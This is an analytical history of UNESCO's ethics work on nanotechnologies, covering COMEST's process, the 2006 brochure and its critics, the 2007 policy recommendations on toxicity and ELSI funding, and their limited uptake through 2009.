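# UNESCO's nanotechnology ethics work and its later work on AI ethics

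## How UNESCO came to study the ethics of nanotechnology, 1993 to 2006

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a programme in bioethics, the ethics of biology and medicine, that dates from 1993. In 2003 one of its advisory bodies, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST, after its French name), took up the ethics of nanotechnology, and in 2007 it issued policy recommendations on the subject. This was the commission's first work on an emerging technology. Both the bioethics programme and the nanotechnology work are relevant to the origins of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

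### Nanotechnologies in the early 2000s

A nanometre is one billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Nanotechnologies are techniques for designing, making and using structures by controlling their shape and size at that scale, where a material can have different properties from a larger piece of the same material. Norio Taniguchi of Tokyo Science University coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for a production method. By 2004 it covered so many tools and applications that Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering preferred the plural, and UNESCO followed them, as Henk ten Have explains in his introduction to *Nanotechnologies, ethics and politics* (2007). Ten Have directed UNESCO's Division of Ethics of Science and Technology and edited the book.

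Most of the research was materials science. Companies were already selling cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers with nanoscale ingredients, and governments hoped for better diagnostic tests, water filters and energy technology. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a 2007 essay in the American journal *The New Atlantis*, put US federal spending on nanotechnology at around $1.4 billion a year. China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Mexico also had extensive programmes, which is one reason COMEST's chairperson, Pilar Armanet, thought it was a mistake to treat the ethics of nanotechnology as a concern only for rich countries.

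The most concrete worry was toxicity. In 2002 Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnologist at Rice University, reported that her team had looked for toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials and found none, in a field producing more than 12,000 citations a year. Dozens of studies followed, including one in which buckyballs, a type of manufactured carbon molecule, appeared to cause brain damage in fish. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, wanted a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles. The two British academies asked for a full safety assessment before companies put nanoparticles into products. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that required some of the federal money to go to studying "societal, ethical, and environmental concerns".

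### Experts, states and the texts each can produce

UNESCO already had an ethics programme when it began studying nanotechnology. It had worked on the human genome project in the 1980s, and in 1993 its member states created the International Bioethics Committee (IBC), a body of independent experts. An intergovernmental committee of state representatives joined it in 1999 to examine the IBC's advice. According to *The global governance of human cloning*, each committee has 36 members.

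COMEST dates from 1998 and extended the programme beyond biology and medicine. The Director-General, who heads UNESCO, picks its eighteen members, and they serve as individuals and not as delegates of their countries. Armanet gives its mandate in four parts:

- to be a forum where experts exchange ideas and experience;
- to use that exchange to detect early signs of risk;
- to advise decision-makers about those risks;
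- to promote dialogue between scientists, decision-makers and the public.

Before 2003 the commission had applied this mandate to information technology, fresh water, energy and outer space. Ten Have's division served as the secretariat for both COMEST and the IBC. COMEST had no counterpart to the intergovernmental bioethics committee, so there was no group of states between it and the Director-General.

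COMEST's opinions are therefore the advice of eighteen people, and states neither vote on them nor have to respond to them. The norms that carry UNESCO's authority come from the General Conference, where all member states meet every two years. *UNESCO and Human Rights* (Symonides and Volodin, 1999) explains how these norms differ in legal force. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. Declarations and Recommendations need a simple majority and do not formally bind anyone, although states are supposed to submit every adopted text to their own competent authorities within a year.

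The difference between a Declaration and a Recommendation is smaller, and easy to miss. A Declaration states principles. A Recommendation typically asks governments to do particular things, such as pass legislation, and UNESCO's constitution provides for states to report on what they have done about it. The reporting clause names conventions and Recommendations but not Declarations. When the General Conference wanted reports on its 1978 Declaration on Race and Racial Prejudice, it passed a separate resolution asking for them. An advocacy organisation, Right to Education, in *UNESCO instruments*, holds that Recommendations oblige states politically and morally even though they have no legal force. (The vocabulary is unhelpful here. COMEST's "policy recommendations" of 2007 are expert advice. The AI Recommendation of 2021 is an instrument of the member states.)

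### How the states made a bioethics Declaration

By 2005 the bioethics programme had taken three Declarations from expert advice to adoption: on the human genome in 1997, on human genetic data in 2003, and on bioethics as a whole in 2005. The same officials handled the 2005 Declaration and COMEST's first work on nanotechnology at the same time.

In 2001 the General Conference asked the Director-General for technical and legal studies on whether universal norms in bioethics were possible. He gave the task to the IBC, which finished its report on 13 June 2003. The committee favoured a Declaration, at least at first, because the field kept changing and a Declaration could win the widest agreement. In October 2003 the General Conference judged it "opportune and desirable" to set universal standards and told the Director-General to bring a draft to its next session. According to UNESCO's own account,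 which Maurice (2005) reposted in *Towards a Declaration on Universal Norms on Bioethics*, the IBC would do the first drafting in close consultation with the intergovernmental committee, and there would be hearings from the start for states, other UN agencies and non-governmental organisations.

Two years of drafting followed. In January 2005 Michael Kirby, a judge of the High Court of Australia and a member of the drafting group, described how the group had gone through the proposed amendments article by article and found that many overlapped and many cancelled each other out. He praised ten Have's secretariat for posting the emerging text online, where anyone could follow the changes. A draft dated 24 June 2005 was public that summer, and on 19 October 2005 the General Conference adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights unanimously and by acclamation.

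To reach unanimity, states bargained over their interests, which led to vague wording on the beginning and end of life, according to *The global governance of human cloning*. UNESCO described the Declaration as a general framework within which it was "still up to States to create legal texts" (UN News Centre, *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, 2005).

A more basic objection was that an organisation of governments should not write ethics at all, and should leave the matter to professions, civil society and public debate. Governments that had their own bioethics laws worried instead that a UNESCO text might contradict them. Ten Have answers both by pointing out that most of UNESCO's 192 member states had no adequate ethics committees, teaching or legislation. The least developed among them were often the ones asking for common standards, because a country without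 rules can become a testing ground for experiments that other countries forbid. This is a good reason to have some shared minimum, but it does not settle how detailed the minimum should be or who should write it, and states went on to quarrel over both.

### Nanotechnology comes in without a mandate

COMEST first discussed nanotechnologies in Rio de Janeiro in December 2003. Two months earlier, UNESCO's member states had ordered the bioethics Declaration, but no state body had ordered any work on nanotechnology. UNESCO also sponsored a paper by the Dutch ethicist Bert Gordijn, who wanted to avoid both utopian and apocalyptic visions of the field. *Superficial consideration of nanoethics* (2005), a blog post, complained that Gordijn promised a paper about method but made normative judgements with little study of the actual issues.

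After a second round of debate in Bangkok in March 2005, UNESCO set up a temporary expert group with members from Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The group met in Paris in July and December to work out what the technology and its ethical issues were, and what international action UNESCO could take. Its papers on the science and ethics became the 2007 book, which includes a chapter by Gordijn on nanomedicine. Its proposals for action contributed to the policy recommendations.

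A special session of COMEST in June 2006 showed how much this differed from the bioethics procedure. The US mission to UNESCO described the session in a cable, which the New Zealand news site Scoop published as *Unesco Ethics Programs, the Sky's the Limit* (2006). Ten Have reminded the members that the ethics of nanotechnology was not in UNESCO's work programme, and asked whether it should be. The chair replied that COMEST could and should advise the Director-General to add it, but that governments would decide.

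The cable is partisan. The United States opposed new normative instruments, and in October 2005 it had persuaded the General Conference to halt a feasibility study for a declaration on science ethics and settle for "reflection" by the Director-General. Its diplomats saw in COMEST "a constant problem of meddlesome activism". But the cable also contains a serious argument about expert advice. UNESCO's experts and secretariat could issue publications and policy papers that no state had reviewed, and people could then cite these as de facto standards even if the states never adopted a norm. According to the cable, one COMEST member approved of this process, calling it an important way of exercising the commission's independence.

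### Ten Have's case for prospective ethics

Ten Have explains the reasoning behind the whole exercise in the book's introduction. He starts from technology assessment, the evaluation of new technologies for policy-makers, which many countries took up from the 1970s. He argues that worries about values had helped to start the practice, but that it had narrowed to safety, effectiveness and above all cost. He sees two causes. First, assessors treated a technology as a neutral means, so that values came in only when somebody applied it. Second, bioethics had itself begun to work like engineering, applying a handful of principles (usually respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) to a case until the problem became manageable. In his view, this kind of ethics shares the technical outlook that raised the problem, and so is badly placed to question that outlook.

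His remedy is to ask two kinds of moral question and keep them apart. Questions that arise within a technology take it as given and concern its responsible use, as in debates over the moral status of the embryo in stem cell research or the proper conditions for donating eggs and sperm. Other questions concern whether moral values justify the technology itself and what values its developers have built into it. He gives the example of transplantation, where an ethicist who asks only whether the donor consented has already accepted that people own their bodies as property, an idea that itself needs examining.

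In nanotechnology, the questions within the technology concern health, safety and the environment. Ten Have's questions about the technology itself concern its long-term effect on global society and the danger of a "nano-divide", a wider gap between rich and poor countries. He applies his own definition loosely here, because asking who will gain from nanotechnologies is different from asking whether they are justified. A government could accept everything he writes about fair shares without doubting the research programme. The distinction is still useful because it makes clear that funding toxicology research does not address all the ethical questions.

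The main argument for acting early was that ethical study tends to begin only after a technology has spread and the public has taken sides. Nanotechnologies were still taking shape, so there was a "rare opportunity" to examine the issues first and influence the direction of the work. Armanet concedes in the preface that any such assessment can only be preliminary, because nobody can predict precisely how science will develop. The opportunity was already closing, because products were on sale and the ETC Group was campaigning for its moratorium.

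Some philosophers doubted that nanotechnology raised any new ethical issues, while others were announcing a new discipline of "nano-ethics". Ten Have takes neither side. He writes that some issues, "new or not", need attention now, and that it will become clear only with later developments whether they are new and whether the discipline deserves its name.

This is a good reply to the charge of unoriginality, because a particle can be toxic even if the question it raises is familiar. It is a weaker reply to the complaint, made in The New Atlantis the same year, that nanoethics was premature. On that view, bioethics had dealt with medical practices that already existed, while nanoethicists were speculating about machines that might prove impossible, and safety was the only concern with anything close to a consensus behind it. The complaint is fair to much of what people wrote under the name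 of nanoethics, but less fair to questions about patents, secrecy and who pays for research, because those concerned laboratories and budgets that existed in 2006.

### The brochure of 2006

While COMEST was still deliberating, UNESCO published its first public text on the subject, *The Ethics and Politics of Nanotechnology*. The 26-page brochure was a companion to one on human cloning from the year before. Ten Have says it was meant to explain to all member states what nanotechnology is and to point out some ethical issues, "without taking any position". It was online by 17 June 2006, when the blogger Movanet quoted from it in *UNESCO's view on Nanotech* (2006).

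UNESCO's main concern was knowledge and who gets it. It held that risk analysis could not cover everything that mattered, and listed other concerns, including intellectual property, secrecy, the legitimacy of scientific results, and a "knowledge divide" that would result from both funding and patent law. The list reflects a broader concern with science as an institution, and with whether nanotechnology would proceed like the science of the past or whether political, social and legal pressure would turn it into something less familiar.

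Sophie Hebden reported for the news site SciDev.Net that, according to the brochure, Brazil, China and India had gained ground in nanotechnology research over fifteen years, helped by the internet and international collaboration. UNESCO expected such countries to keep up in research but fall behind in regulation, which would leave their people less protected. It also expected access to knowledge to become more unequal within nations than between them, because a country's experts now talked more readily to colleagues abroad than to poor people at home. According to a newsletter's summary of *The Ethics and Politics of Nanotechnology* (2006), poorer countries might lack the reliable information needed to limit exposure to hazardous materials, and governments should require open access to the results of publicly funded research. *Nanotechnologies, ethics and the millennium development goals*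 (Gohir, 2006) quotes UNESCO's prediction that public involvement would move "upstream", into scientific work itself.

A section called "Distractions" deals with the two topics that most people had heard of. One was "grey goo", the possibility that self-replicating nanomachines might run out of control, which Eric Drexler had raised in his book *Engines of Creation*. By one estimate, they would need three or four hours to consume the biosphere. *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* recounts that the idea reached a wide public only in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* magazine that society might have to give up some technologies, perhaps including this one. The novelist Michael Crichton then wrote a thriller based on the idea.

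UNESCO answered that no self-replicating nanotechnological object existed, unless things like DNA and viruses counted, but that philosophers and scientists spoke as if such objects existed or soon would. It attributed this habit to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by itself, beyond social or governmental control. Because there were no experiments to argue about, people in the debate could only be for or against nanotechnology as a whole.

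The other distraction was "post-humanism", the use of nanotechnology to enhance human beings, for example with sensors in the retina. Here UNESCO found the opposite mistake. Doping in sport, genetic screening and the privacy of the devices we carry had already raised these dilemmas, but people talked about them as future problems to prepare for.

The arguments for treating grey goo and post-humanism as distractions are quite different. The objection to grey goo is that it is not real yet, which is a weak objection in a programme meant to look ahead. The remark about determinism gives a better reason, because a debate about unstoppable machines leaves nothing for policy to do. The objection to post-humanism is that enhancement is already real, but that is a reason to discuss it in better terms rather than call it a distraction. COMEST seems to have recognised this, since its policy recommendations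 list enhancement of the body among the subjects for public debate.

### What the critics got right

The Foresight Institute made four observations in *UNESCO on nanotechnology ethics & politics*. In one, it agreed that grey goo and enhancement had drawn attention away from more fundamental issues. This agreement is notable because Drexler and colleagues had founded the institute in 1986 to promote nanotechnology.

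UNESCO had quoted a definition of nanotechnology, "research conducted at the nanoscale", and rejected it as too broad. Foresight objected that the definition is too narrow, because a technology is more than research. Foresight is right, though the 2007 book used a definition that includes production and application.

A more serious complaint concerned the brochure's statement that there were "no convincing experimental or engineering demonstrations of even very simple molecular control". Foresight told UNESCO to read the news. Taken literally, the statement was too strong, since IBM researchers had positioned single xenon atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope in 1989. But it was well supported as a claim about Drexler's larger idea of machines that build objects molecule by molecule. The US National Research Council noted in late 2006 that the work so far had consisted mainly of "abstract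 models", and called for experiments that would lead to demonstrations.

Foresight's last point answered UNESCO's question about what incentives, beyond commercial viability, could get scientists to work on water, energy and disease in the poorest countries. Foresight said that many scientists were already doing so, and that the hard part was getting a product to the stage where somebody could make and sell it in volume. Gohir supports this with the case of AIDS treatment in Africa, where patents and lack of money caused fatal delays. But Foresight also proposed that governments and foundations offer large contracts for products that the poor need. Those contracts are an incentive from outside the ordinary market, so the disagreement is over at which stage to apply the money.

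Tim Harper, a nanotechnology consultant, gave a kinder but in a way more damaging review in a blog post that borrows the brochure's title, *The Ethics and Politics of Nanotechnology*. He called the brochure competent and well thought out, but said that almost half of it was the standard introduction to the technology, that it offered no solutions, and that it avoided the issue at the end. The brochure closes by describing nanotechnology as "at a crossroads", with consensus depending on how people define it and on who gets included as a result.

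The long introduction is easy to defend, as Harper partly does himself, since ministries in some 190 countries did not usually read nanotechnology reports. "No solutions" is a little unfair, given the brochure's proposal on open access. He is right about the ending. If everything depends on who is included, readers in government would want to know who should be included and by what procedure, and the brochure does not explain either. Ten Have could reply that the brochure was never meant to take a position, but it had already taken one by listing the two most famous fears about nanotechnology under "Distractions".

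## The 2007 policy recommendations on nanotechnologies

The brochure did not settle who should take part in decisions about nanotechnologies, or by what procedure. COMEST partly answered these questions in the thirteen pages of advice that followed, UNESCO's *Nanotechnologies and ethics: Policies and Actions* (2007), by explaining whom it had consulted and in what order. The commission makes its proposals under 24 numbered headings in four groups.

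### Ethicists, then scientists, then policy-makers

After the sessions in Rio de Janeiro and Bangkok and the expert group's two meetings in 2005, the commission debated an outline of the recommendations in June 2006. Scientists commented on the proposals in Paris on 16 and 17 November. In December, at its Dakar session, the commission incorporated further suggestions and adopted the text. UNESCO then prepared it in six languages for the 2007 General Conference, according to COMEST's *Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2009), a draft review of the commission's own work.

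The order of the three phases followed from the three kinds of people COMEST wanted to involve: philosophers and ethicists, scientists, and policy-makers. In the first phase, the expert group, which included a physicist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences alongside ethicists, reviewed the ethical issues and looked for ways UNESCO could address them. In the second, researchers working on nanotechnologies tested whether the proposals were relevant. The third was for consulting "major significant stakeholders" about what was politically feasible.

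COMEST explains this order only briefly, saying that the experts' ideas had to address the moral concerns of scientists and of society at large. Another advantage is that no government could strike out an idea before the ethicists had formulated it. But the second phase brought in scientists and not society at large, and it left only a few weeks between their meeting and the adoption in Dakar. For the bioethics Declaration, by contrast, independent experts wrote the first draft, and governments then negotiated the text before adopting it.

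It is unclear when the third phase took place. According to the 2007 text, it would begin as soon as UNESCO had published the report. In the 2009 review, however, COMEST describes the published document as the result of that consultation. There may have been some informal soundings before publication, but the 2007 version was written closer to the events and is more likely to be right. If so, COMEST adopted its policy advice before it had systematically asked policy-makers whether they could use it.

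### What the expert chapters supplied

The expert group's papers, which ten Have edited as the 2007 book, contained more material than the commission used. Joachim Schummer, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wrote the survey of ethical issues. He starts with the definition of nanotechnology, because the ethical issues depend on it. If nanotechnology means working with structures of 1 to 100 nanometres to obtain new properties, it includes most of chemistry and materials science (the repeating unit in a glucose crystal is about 1.5 nanometres long) and raises no new ethical issues. If it means the future technology Drexler envisioned, novelists and futurologists have already supplied the ethical issues along with the definition. Schummer instead works from a list of what researchers were doing and discusses the issues one by one.

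Some of these, such as toxicity, patents and enhancement, are familiar from the brochure, but others are more unusual. Schummer objects to secrecy in military research because it removes part of the field from democratic control, and he expects armies to try out enhancement on soldiers, who have limited civil rights. He also looks at raw materials. South Africa had 89 percent of the world's platinum resources, and chemists were trying to develop nanoscale catalysts that would need less platinum or none. He advises the country to research both new uses for platinum and substitutes for it, so that it is prepared if someone else finds a substitute first.

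Erin Court and colleagues at the University of Toronto, who wrote the chapter on developing countries, are more hopeful. In 2004 they asked 63 experts, 38 of them from developing countries, which nanotechnologies were most likely to benefit such countries within ten years. They used a Delphi survey, in which panellists answer in several rounds and see a summary of the others' reasons in between. The team sorted the answers into twenty applications, and the panel ranked energy first, followed by agriculture, water treatment and the diagnosis of disease. The ranking is useful for a ministry with a small research budget, but it has two limitations. The team recruited the panellists from contacts made in an earlier survey of nanotechnology activity, and it did not ask them whether conventional technology, such as an ordinary water filter, would do the same job for less money than nanotechnology.

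The two chapters differ on raw materials. The ETC Group had warned that synthetic substitutes would put miners and farm workers in poor countries out of work. Court and colleagues reject this, arguing that workforces have adapted to every earlier wave of technology, while Schummer thinks the effects on national economies could be drastic. COMEST leans towards Schummer. It advises countries whose resources are at risk to look for nanotechnology research that suits them and for the best use of those resources. It also asks for a cost-benefit comparison with alternative technologies, which the Delphi survey lacked.

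### Five features and four groups of action

COMEST lists five features of nanotechnologies that raise ethical concerns:

- their invisibility in use, which makes it hard to control them or trace their effects, as with nuclear technology;
- the speed of their development, which makes it hard to identify long-term effects and respond to them;
- military and security uses, which could conflict with human rights;
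- effects on countries that take no part in developing them;
- the risk of a nano-divide.

Only invisibility has much to do with size. The other four would apply about as well to genetic engineering or computing. The list is therefore a rather weak account of what is distinctive about nanotechnologies, but it is easy to reuse for another technology.

The first group of actions concerns an ethical framework. COMEST asks UNESCO to continue working out which principles could guide the field, but does not supply the framework itself. It insists on public accountability and transparency in decisions about investment and research, especially where military interests are involved. It wants trade unions and environmental, health and public safety groups to take part in policymaking, and UNESCO to help developing countries build the capacity for this. It also asks UNESCO to compile a database of existing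 policies, codes of conduct and guidelines, and later turn it into an observatory.

The most ambitious proposal in this group is an International Commission for Nanotechnologies and Ethics, which would monitor new issues continuously. It was meant to respond faster than COMEST, which held its public sessions only every two years. But COMEST does not explain who would sit on the new commission, who it would report to, or how its job would differ from COMEST's own task of detecting early signs of risk. Court and colleagues had suggested a looser network of people from government, universities, industry and civil society, because treaties are slow to negotiate and states often comply with them poorly.

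The second group lists subjects that need public debate: health and the environment, risk assessment, medicine, privacy and intellectual property. Most of these entries only describe a problem. One practical suggestion is that applicants for nanotechnology grants should have to identify the risks of their work and explain how they would manage them. On privacy, COMEST discusses tiny cameras and tracking devices, and thinks the public should debate whether anyone may use them and on what conditions.

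The third group of recommendations concerns education. COMEST wants scientists and engineers to study ethics at every level of training, and social scientists who work on nanotechnologies to learn some of the science. UNESCO could survey existing courses and draft a basic one. Much of this extended work already under way. Ten Have describes an education programme, begun in 2004, that had recorded about 100 ethics courses and found that they typically lacked a firm institutional basis. His division had also opened an online Global Ethics Observatory in December 2005, and was building a database of laws and guidelines for it that closely resembles the one COMEST requested.

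The same group includes a proposal for voluntary ethical guidelines that countries, companies and scientific organisations could adopt, and that might "inspire national regulations". COMEST suggests drafting them as part of UNESCO's "ongoing reflection" on science ethics. The General Conference had used the word "reflection" in October 2005, so COMEST was probably keeping its proposal within what the member states had left open. Voluntary rules were also common in the field at the time. The European Commission announced in 2007 that it would adopt a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research, and did so in a recommendation to EU member states.

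The fourth group deals with research policy. COMEST asks for more research on health effects, the disposal of nanomaterials and the labelling of consumer goods. It also wants social scientists to study how different cultures understand nanotechnologies, and countries to set up national committees modelled on COMEST. This group also includes the proposal to reserve part of the research budget for ethical, legal and social issues.

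COMEST often draws on bioethics in its more specific recommendations. It wants UNESCO to apply the principles of the 2005 bioethics Declaration to nanomedicine, and it cites the same Declaration on sharing benefits and on cooperation between rich and poor countries. It uses the Human Genome Project as its model for funding research on social issues. Nanotechnology was a new subject for COMEST, but its work on it depended heavily on UNESCO's older bioethics programme.

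### Toxicity and the precautionary principle

Toxicity was the most urgent issue in the field, and the one on which the experts had given the most definite advice. COMEST describes three gaps in scientists' knowledge. They had not agreed on what toxicity means for engineered nanomaterials, they were unclear how to test for it even with a definition, and they had no systematic studies of many materials.

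Schummer explains why existing rules left a gap. The smaller a particle is, the larger the share of its atoms that lie on the surface, and surface atoms behave differently from those inside. Particles of the same substance but different sizes can therefore differ in how they react and pass through biological membranes. Regulators, however, classified chemicals by composition alone. A manufacturer could pass testing with large particles of a substance and then sell it as small particles that were toxic.

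Some evidence of harm already existed. Besides the study of buckyballs in fish, Court and colleagues cite experiments in which inhaled nanoparticles travelled along the olfactory nerves into the brains of mammals, and others in which carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in the lungs of mice. They add that animal studies alone cannot predict the effects on people. These results justified concern about particular materials but were not enough to set a safe level of exposure.

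COMEST compares nanomaterials with asbestos, whose toxic effects were slow to appear. The comparison concerns this delay and does not imply that nanomaterials are as dangerous as asbestos. If a disease takes decades to develop, the absence of sick workers in the first few years is weak evidence of safety, and many people have already been exposed by the time the evidence is clear. People devised the precautionary principle for cases like this. In its usual form, it holds that where serious harm is plausible, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to delay protective measures.

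Despite the asbestos comparison, COMEST does not call for such measures. It writes that the applicability of the principle "would need to be studied and discussed", and that uncertainty should not delay "the necessary debate". The principle is meant to prevent delays in protection, but COMEST uses it to argue against delaying discussion. Schummer had advised governments to follow the principle and regulate nanoparticles before companies produced and marketed them, starting at the national level because international rules would take longer.

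COMEST does not explain why it stopped short of this, but the most likely reason is political. Ten Have writes that the precautionary principle is controversial internationally, which is why COMEST had asked a group of experts to analyse it and published their report in 2005. COMEST was therefore asking for a study of a principle it had just studied, although the earlier report covered the principle in general and not nanomaterials. The text is also inconsistent, because the section on education lists "the implementation of the precautionary principle" among the things students should learn.

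A more respectable reason for caution is that a regulator cannot set a limit for a material if nobody can define or measure its toxicity, and the principle on its own does not specify an alternative. But even without a limit, a government could treat the nanoscale form of a substance as a new substance that needs its own tests, or require companies to report where they use it. COMEST could have recommended either measure without claiming to know how dangerous the materials were.

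### Who should do what, by when and with what money

Recommendations of this kind can be tested against the practice of Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology, which Michèle Jean, Édith Deleury and Diane Duquet describe in the 2007 book. For each recommendation, the commission tries to name the party that should act, suggest how to act, and specify the intended outcome and, where relevant, a timeline. When it cannot identify a responsible party or a way to carry out the recommendation, it sometimes issues a "cautionary note" instead.

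By this standard, most of COMEST's proposals are cautionary notes, and none has a deadline. COMEST gives the clearest tasks to UNESCO, which should set up the international commission, build the database and promote ethics courses. That makes some sense because COMEST's job is to advise UNESCO's Director-General, but UNESCO does not regulate chemicals or fund laboratories. On toxicity, COMEST states that "further research is needed" without saying who should do it. Companies were already selling the products, but COMEST mentions them mainly as possible users of the voluntary guidelines and in a remark about corporate social responsibility.

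The French national research centre's ethics committee had published eight recommendations with much the same content in October 2006 (Times Higher Education, 2006). The committee called for a debate with scientists, policy-makers and the public, more ethical awareness among researchers, and short guides to the issues. Such advice is easier to use when it comes from a committee inside a research organisation, because readers know it is addressed to them.

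Only one of COMEST's proposals, the one on ELSI research, indicates where money would come from. ELSI research studies a technology's ethical, legal and social issues alongside the technical work. COMEST wants UNESCO to recommend that countries spend "a certain percentage" of their nanotechnology research budgets on it, as was already the practice in human genome research. COMEST gives no figure, although the genome programme it cites had a specific one.

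### The genome precedent

James Watson, the first director of the genome project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced in October 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society. The share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress set it by law at "not less than 5 percent" (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) reports that the programme's funding grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18 million in 2013, by which time it had supported more than 480 projects. The 5 percent share came to $23.53 million in 2023, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's summary *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

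COMEST also had Dutch figures to choose from. The Dutch government set aside 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and the Netherlands Genomics Initiative allocated 5 percent from 2004. Applied to the roughly $1.4 billion a year the US government was spending on nanotechnology, a share of 3 to 5 percent would have produced $42 million to $70 million. In South Africa, where Court and colleagues put total spending at about $3 million, 5 percent would have been $150,000, enough for a few researchers. A percentage works well where the research budget is large, but it provides little money in the countries COMEST was most worried about. This is an argument for adding international funds, which COMEST does not discuss.

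The American experience also shows that reserving a percentage of a budget does not determine who controls the money. In 1996 Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference by the genome centre that funded it. Her temporary successor, the sociologist Troy Duster, wanted the group to be independent and called the 95 to 5 split absurd, asking, "What about 50:50?" Andrews recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The year before she resigned, the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) included a paper on the programme subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?"

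Dolan and colleagues nevertheless credit ELSI research with contributing to the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination and to UNESCO's Declaration on the human genome. They also think it would be a mistake to require every such programme to affect policy directly. COMEST was right to see the genome project as a useful precedent, but it adopted the idea of a reserved share without the two things that mattered most in practice, the size of the share and the independence of the people who spend it.

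### For and against open wording

COMEST had good reasons to word its recommendations loosely at this early stage. The facts were uncertain, and "nanotechnologies" was a changing list of research topics, so a detailed rule might soon have applied to the wrong things. UNESCO's members ranged from countries with large research programmes to countries with no ethics committees at all, and a single deadline or percentage would not have suited all of them. The states had given COMEST no mandate for this work, and the United States was already suspicious of it, so a text full of instructions to governments might have ended the exercise. The commission also planned to work out specific activities in the third phase, once it knew what was politically possible.

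The last of these reasons is the weakest, because leaving the practical decisions to a later consultation used up some of the time gained by starting early. Leaving them open also meant that nobody could check whether a government had followed the advice, since a country that spent 0.1 percent of its nanotechnology budget on ELSI research would have satisfied the recommendation as fully as one that spent 5 percent.

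Scientific uncertainty is a good reason not to set an exposure limit, but it doesn't affect whether to name a responsible ministry or suggest a budget share. COMEST could have proposed a share of 3 to 5 percent for countries with large programmes, with a review after three years. It would have been just as honest about what was unknown, and a research ministry could have accepted the figure, refused it or argued for a different one.

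## What became of the recommendations, 2008 to 2017

COMEST met in Paris in November 2008, nearly two years after adopting its recommendations on nanotechnologies. Its members were concerned that few people knew of the recommendations and that nobody had taken steps to carry them out. COMEST reported this in a status review that it drafted for its June 2009 session in Kuala Lumpur.

The General Conference had received the text only in 2007, so it was early to expect new laws or budgets. But the members' proposed remedy suggests that time was not the main problem. They wanted a working group with its own resources to update the document regularly in 2010 and 2011 and to record in UNESCO's Global Ethics Observatory which policies countries had adopted. Until then, UNESCO apparently had no regular way to find out whether anyone had used the advice.

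### Brussels, Doha and the Arab declaration

To make the document better known, COMEST's members took copies to a conference at the European Parliament in Brussels on 2 April 2009. NanoCap, a European project that helped trade unions and environmental groups form their own positions on nanotechnology, organised the conference. The audience was well chosen, since the recommendations had asked for both groups to take part in policymaking, but it had already gone further than COMEST on toxicity. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an EU record of a later conference on nanotechnology ethics, one of the groups' demands was "no data, no exposure", meaning that workers should not come into contact with a material until somebody has tested it.

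In May 2009 UNESCO and its Islamic counterpart, ISESCO, held an expert meeting in Doha, with the COMEST document as the basis for discussion. An announcement that a blogger reposted as *Development of Nanotechnologies* (2009) said that forty participants were expected and expressed hope that the Arab region would become "capable of implementing the recommendations". It summarized the recommendations as an ethical framework, public debate and ethics education, omitting the fourth group of proposals, on research policy.

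The experts in Doha asked UNESCO to start work on a "Declaration on the Ethics of Nanotechnologies in the Arab States". Under a possible timetable in COMEST's status review, a steering committee of eight to ten people would write a first draft, perhaps in Amman, by the end of 2009. Governments and others would comment in 2010, the Arab states would adopt the text in 2011, and the General Conference would endorse it later that year. This was the most promising idea from the nanotechnology work, because it would have turned the advice of eighteen experts into a text that governments had adopted. But the schedule was tight, given that the 2005 bioethics Declaration had taken just as long to draft even with a standing committee to do the work.

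The participants also had different technologies in mind. Nanowerk's *Proposal for establishing an Arab Council on Nanotechnology* (2009) reports a talk by Mukhles Sowwan of Al-Quds University, who proposed a council to raise awareness of molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by positioning atoms precisely. He thought it would almost certainly arrive between 2020 and 2025, but it did not. The idea was Drexler's, and UNESCO's 2006 brochure had treated it as having no experimental support. A regional declaration would have had to settle whether it covered such machines or the nanoparticles in products already on sale.

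There is no sign that anyone drafted the declaration. Ten years after Doha, the Arab states adopted a more general text, UNESCO's *Charter of Ethics of Science and Technology in the Arab Region*. Institutions in the region began work on it in 2017 under the Arab League, more than 500 people contributed, and the League's summit approved it as guidance on 31 March 2019. The charter deliberately leaves out the problems of particular fields, on the grounds that modern sciences are too interconnected for separate codes to be enough. It asks governments to check that products meet safety standards and to assess the effects of widely used technologies, which would cover nanomaterials. But its survey of earlier Arab initiatives, which goes back to a Tunisian decree of 1990, does not include the Doha proposal, so there is little reason to treat the charter as that proposal's successor.

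### The working group and the loss of American money

The working group is harder to trace. NANOTEC, Thailand's national nanotechnology centre, posted an undated news item about a meeting in Brussels of a COMEST "Working Group on the Ethics of Nanotechnologies". According to the item, the group had eighteen members, the same number as the whole commission, so the reporter may have confused the two. John Crowley, who headed UNESCO's science ethics division, told the meeting that military interests were distorting research. He also worried that particles designed to kill the bacteria that cause foot odour might kill other organisms after being washed down the drain. COMEST planned to ask member states for their views, but no report from the group is known.

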